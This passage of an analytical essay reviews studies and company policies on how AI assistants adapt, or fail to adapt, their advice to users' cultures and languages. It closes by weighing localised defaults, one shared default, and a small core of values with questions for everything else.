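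*CCD-Bench* (2025) complicates the idea that models simply lean Western. It gave them decisions with several options, each legitimate in some group of cultures. The models tended to choose options typical of Nordic and Germanic countries and to justify them by the importance of planning for the future and getting results, rarely by assertiveness or gender equality. The test was entirely in English, which may have influenced the choices.

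*Whose Norms?* (2026) looked at how AI models handle conflicts between a personal preference and a custom. The models favoured the preference mainly when everyone involved shared it, when little was at stake, or when the person gave comfort or convenience as the reason. They favoured the custom more often when the case involved respect, hospitality, family obligation or ritual. This doesn't look like blanket individualism, though the models tested included small ones such as Llama 3.1 8B, which are much weaker than the assistants most people use.

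### Does the language of the question change the advice?

Won and Hu, in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (August 2026), took 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an English-language advice forum and put them to eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4o and GPT-5.5. They compared two methods for each of 12 languages. For Korean, for example, the model either received the question in Korean and answered in Korean, with the answer then translated into English, or answered in English after being told to reply as a native Korean speaker.

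In a separate task, the models chose whether to recommend that the person confront the issue directly, withdraw, or redirect (take a less direct approach, such as proposing a compromise or bringing in a mediator).

| How the model worked | Confront | Redirect | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| In English | 34.1% | 52.0% | 13.9% |
| In the other language | 28.8% | 57.6% | 13.5% |
| In English, as a "native speaker" | 32.3% | 53.4% | 14.3% |

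Having a model work in another language moved about one recommendation in 20 from confrontation towards something gentler. Telling it to pose as a native speaker had less than half that effect, and produced advice that sounded warm but gave less help with planning what to do. In one example, a user's boyfriend answers every complaint with "I didn't mean to". GPT-5.5 writing in Korean suggested telling him that the feedback was meant to help the relationship, but when posing as a Korean speaker it suggested demanding that he take responsibility.

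A developer who localises an assistant by telling it to act like a local will therefore get different advice from one who lets it work in the local language. Won and Hu point out that neither version is necessarily closer to what Koreans would advise, because they did not ask any Koreans. Software translated the questions and models scored the answers, but the main pattern held when the researchers kept only the best translations and when a second model did the scoring.

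In Jeripity Venkata's audit, the effect of language depended on the assistant. Among users who named their country, Claude's advice was slightly more collectivist in the local language than in English, and Gemini's was slightly more individualist, each by about 0.14 on the five-point scale. GPT-5.4 showed no reliable difference.

### Do models pick up on culture in health questions?

Clinical studies have found that depressed patients in East Asia tend to report more bodily symptoms than Western patients, who often emphasise emotional ones. Sakai, An and colleagues (2025), in *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?*, tested whether AI models reproduce this difference. They told each model to answer as a depressed person from the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan, China or India, and to pick one, three or five symptoms from a list of 14, five of which were bodily.

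The results cover GPT-4o and small versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek. With English instructions, only three of 30 combinations of model and wording matched the clinical pattern. The models mostly gave certain symptoms, such as tiredness, whatever the nationality. Instructions in Japanese, Chinese or Hindi brought the answers closer to the pattern in 15 of the 30 combinations, the number expected by chance. DeepSeek was the only model that improved reliably.

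This failure may not matter much in practice. A model that passed would have assumed that a Japanese user's depression shows up as physical symptoms, which is a guess about an individual from a group average. An assistant needs to notice when a particular user mentions tiredness or pain as a way of expressing distress, and Sakai and colleagues did not test that. The models they tested are also old by now.

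*CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's answers to health questions suited the user's cultural habits. The researchers invented 60 users from Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese backgrounds. Each user kept some customs and avoided others, such as leaving medical decisions to elders or hesitating to question a doctor. The researchers then generated 18 earlier conversations for each user that hinted at these habits without naming a nationality. A model answered 52 real health questions from online forums as if this user had asked them.

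The table gives the results for GPT-5.2, which were typical in their pattern.

| What the model had to go on | Fitted a custom the user kept | Fitted a user who avoided a custom |
|---|---|---|
| Only the health question | 3.5% | 47.3% |
| The earlier conversations | 6.5% | 51.7% |
| The conversations and an instruction to look for cultural cues | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| An explicit list of the user's habits | 22.2% | 50.9% |

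The scores in the right-hand column hardly change. GPT-5.2 suited users who avoided a custom about half the time even when it knew nothing about them, presumably because its ordinary answer leaves customs out. In the left-hand column, information about the user helped, but even with an explicit list the model fit only about one custom in five. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with the list, at 26.7%. DeepSeek-R1, Llama and Qwen did worse than GPT-5.2 when they had only the earlier conversations.

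The test itself may explain some of these low scores. GPT-5.2 wrote the conversations and checklists, marked the answers, and also took the test. It agreed with each of two human markers on fewer than two-thirds of the answers they checked, while the humans agreed with each other on 74%. The researchers had also used GPT-5.2 to pick questions relevant to over 90% of the customs, which is hard to believe for a question about, say, a skin complaint, so a good answer could still have failed many of the checks. They also assigned each user's values at random, so some users may combine habits that few real people would.

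### Chatbots built for one culture

Some developers have tried to build culture into a model from the start. Forane, Ezugwu and colleagues (2026), in *An Ubuntu-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Cognitive Behavioral Mental Health Dialogue*, trained a model for South Africa. Ubuntu is an African philosophy which holds that people become who they are through their ties to others. The team rewrote two CBT techniques, behavioural activation and questioning one's thoughts, to refer to community and spiritual life. The model greets people with *Sawubona*, uses respectful titles such as *Mama* and *Tata*, and may mention the Bible or the ancestors.

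This is one of the few chatbots with deep cultural adaptation, though a South African who isn't religious, or who objects to honouring ancestors, might find it less welcoming than an unadapted one. Clinical psychologists reviewed the model, and the team assessed it on case studies and with software that scores conversation quality. No member of the public had used it.

*An AI-Powered Culturally Aware Chatbot for Stress Detection and Wellness Support* (Bashir and Afzal, 2026) describes Sukoon, a chatbot built for university students in Pakistan. A student answers 20 questions, a classifier rates their stress as low, moderate or high, and a language model then talks to them in English, Urdu or Urdu in Latin script. The classifier was right 89% of the time on the survey data. That data did not come from Pakistani students, but Bashir and Afzal suggest that the classifier's reliance on teacher–student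 relationships reflects Pakistan's hierarchical universities. The cultural part of Sukoon is a set of instructions for the language model to use Urdu expressions and be sensitive to matters such as family expectations and money. Bashir and Afzal tried Sukoon on made-up messages and tested it informally, but did not run a formal user study.

Only the third prototype had a proper trial with users. *Can Virtual Agents Care?* (Truong, Mach and colleagues, 2026) describes an animated character that talks with students about wellbeing. It looks up guidance from Vietnamese and Australian health agencies, among other sources, and remembers earlier conversations. Eleven students in Vietnam and ten in Australia each tried it and a plain language model for 10 to 15 minutes. On a five-point scale, they rated the character higher for coherence (4.02 against 3.02) and for seeming accurate and understanding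 (3.86 against 2.93). The difference in helpfulness ratings could be due to chance. Nineteen of the 21 students preferred the character.

Students in both countries preferred it by a similar margin, which Truong and colleagues take as a sign that the benefit doesn't depend on culture. With about ten people per country, the trial could have missed even a large difference. It also did not compare versions with and without local content. One Vietnamese student liked the character because it remembered their degree and hobbies, which is personalisation rather than cultural adaptation.

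Evidence that older therapy chatbots misread people from other cultures is thinner than one might expect. *Whose bias gets coded?* (Lakshmi S, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) says a 2024 study found that the apps Wysa and Woebot treated statements such as "family pressure is my karma" as symptoms of depression. But the study it cites compares OpenAI's general-purpose models with international survey data and tests neither app. A second reference in the paper's table is to research on a reproductive-health chatbot. The paper also says that developers built both apps almost entirely from Western clinical data, although Wysa's founders started it in Bangalore. The apps may well make such mistakes, but this paper is not evidence that they do.

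### What the makers say

OpenAI has said the most about adapting an assistant to different countries. In May 2025 it announced OpenAI for Countries, a programme of partnerships with governments, and promised AI "of, by and for the needs of each particular country". Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) said it was unclear how far the company would customise ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) says that AI should reflect local "cultural norms and values" as well as local languages and laws, and describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses the national curriculum. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, localisation may change the language or tone of ChatGPT's answers, but not the substance or balance of the facts. If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something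 out, the answer must say what kind of information is missing and why. OpenAI also rules out uses that would undermine human autonomy.

These rules are clearer about facts than about advice. Whether a job offer abroad matters more than caring for one's parents is not a question of fact, so an assistant could give different answers in Estonia and Nigeria without changing the balance of facts in either. The rule on autonomy would presumably forbid a version of the assistant that pressured women into marriage, but it is less clear whether it would forbid one that always mentioned the parents' feelings first.

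Anthropic's *Claude's constitution*, published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company wants its assistant to have. This single document covers all the models Anthropic offers to the general public. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to help people on their own terms and to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while caring whether the person has other good sources of support. Companies that build products on Claude can change many of its defaults within limits Anthropic sets, so a counselling service in Harare could choose defaults that suit its local users.

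Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* is mostly about testing. The company consulted more than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries before releasing Copilot Health, its assistant for health questions, and launched a benchmark that covers 39 African languages. This work can make the same product more reliable in more places without changing the idea of a good life it reflects.

### A default for each country or culture

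With a localised default, an assistant would start from a different picture of wellbeing in different places. *CCD-Bench* supports something close to this, arguing that when people ask for help with a family dispute, the help should be "good for their values" and not simply good. The Ubuntu model puts the idea into practice. Supporters can point out that every assistant already has some default. If the present one suits a user in Stockholm better than one in Lagos, the user in Lagos has to correct it, and may not realise that it needs correcting.

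Stereotyping is one serious objection. A developer who assigned values by nationality would misjudge many users, and the mistakes would fall on people who already disagree with those around them, such as the married woman who wants to keep her job. A supporter can reply that the assistant would treat local values as a first guess and correct it as it learns about the user, but the models that Varadarajan and colleagues tested adjusted very little to what users had revealed.

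The other objection is about who decides what the local values are. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026) reports that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates that would suit the local dialect, culture and law. When an Indigenous community controls a programme, the people who set its values answer to the people who use it. A government that buys a national assistant may not answer to its users in the same way, and may present its own preferences as the nation's culture. A gay user in a country that punishes homosexuality would have the most to fear from this.

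OpenAI's promise to disclose omissions is a safeguard against censorship, but it would protect less against a change of emphasis. An assistant that gives more weight to a father's wishes has left out no information, so the promise would not require it to disclose anything.

### One default for everyone

A shared default would give every user the same starting point. Anthropic's single constitution comes closest to this among the companies, although it also tells Claude to help people on their own terms. The first argument for a shared default is equal treatment. Suppose two sisters, one in Karachi and one in Toronto, ask whether they should marry a man their parents have chosen. If the assistant encourages only the one in Toronto to think about whether she likes him, it has used each sister's address to decide how much her feelings count. A bilingual user could run into the same problem by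 switching languages, since Won and Hu found that the advice changes with the language.

One version is also easier to test, since a company with 50 national versions would need 50 sets of trials. The head-to-head trials of self-help programmes give little reason to expect that adaptation improves results, so the company could argue for spending the money on making one assistant safe.

Critics can object that a shared default is also psychological imperialism, because it makes one culture's ideals the standard for all. An assistant may have more influence than an exported therapy course, because people return to it with all sorts of questions. In Amat-Lefort and colleagues' survey, nearly a third of people who used AI for emotional support did so at least weekly, whereas many people abandon a self-help course early. However, none of the tests above measured whether an assistant's advice changes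 what people value.

Huppertz's point that an idea's origin does not decide its validity is a good defence of breathing exercises or planned activity, which researchers can test. It is a weaker defence of the idea that adults should choose their own careers, because no trial can show that this is the right way to live. Anyone who wants that idea in an assistant's defaults has to argue for it as a moral claim, and many people in Karachi and in Toronto would disagree.

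### A small core, and questions for the rest

A third view is that an assistant should keep only a few commitments the same for every user, such as honesty and help in an emergency, and ask users about the rest. OpenAI gives some support for this in an explanation of the Model Spec, where it says that training models to decide which instructions to obey by OpenAI's own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Varadarajan and colleagues also support it, since they treat culture as something people follow to different degrees and want models to work out where each user stands. Kleinman and Benson earlier gave doctors similar advice, to ask patients what they call the problem.

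With the eldest child who has the job offer, an assistant of this kind might ask what the parents need, who else has a say, and what the user would regret most in ten years. It would not begin by weighing career against duty. One user might say that leaving would be shameful and ask how to turn the job down without resenting it. Another might have decided to go and want help arranging care. Both could come from the same town, and neither would have to correct assumptions based on their nationality.

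The questions are a burden, though, as they are in any personalised programme, and someone in distress may want comfort first. An assistant with a memory, like Truong and colleagues' character, could ask fewer questions, but it would then hold a record of private matters such as family quarrels. Asking also helps only if the answers change the advice. In the CCBENCH tests, even the best model's responses fitted only about a quarter of the customs it had been told the user kept.

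The deeper objection is that asking people what they want is itself individualist, because it treats the person typing as the one who decides. A young man who believes that his parents should choose his career has to take charge of the decision in order to hand it back to them. Even if the assistant asks him who else should have a say, he answers privately and his parents never hear the question. Other users may expect a wise adviser to give guidance, and may think that one who keeps asking questions doesn't know the answer.

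Supporters could concede that the core contains a value, that people may speak for themselves, and defend it as the least demanding one available. The young man can still tell the assistant to put his parents' wishes first. If the default already put parents first, a user who disagreed would have to notice that before asking for something else.
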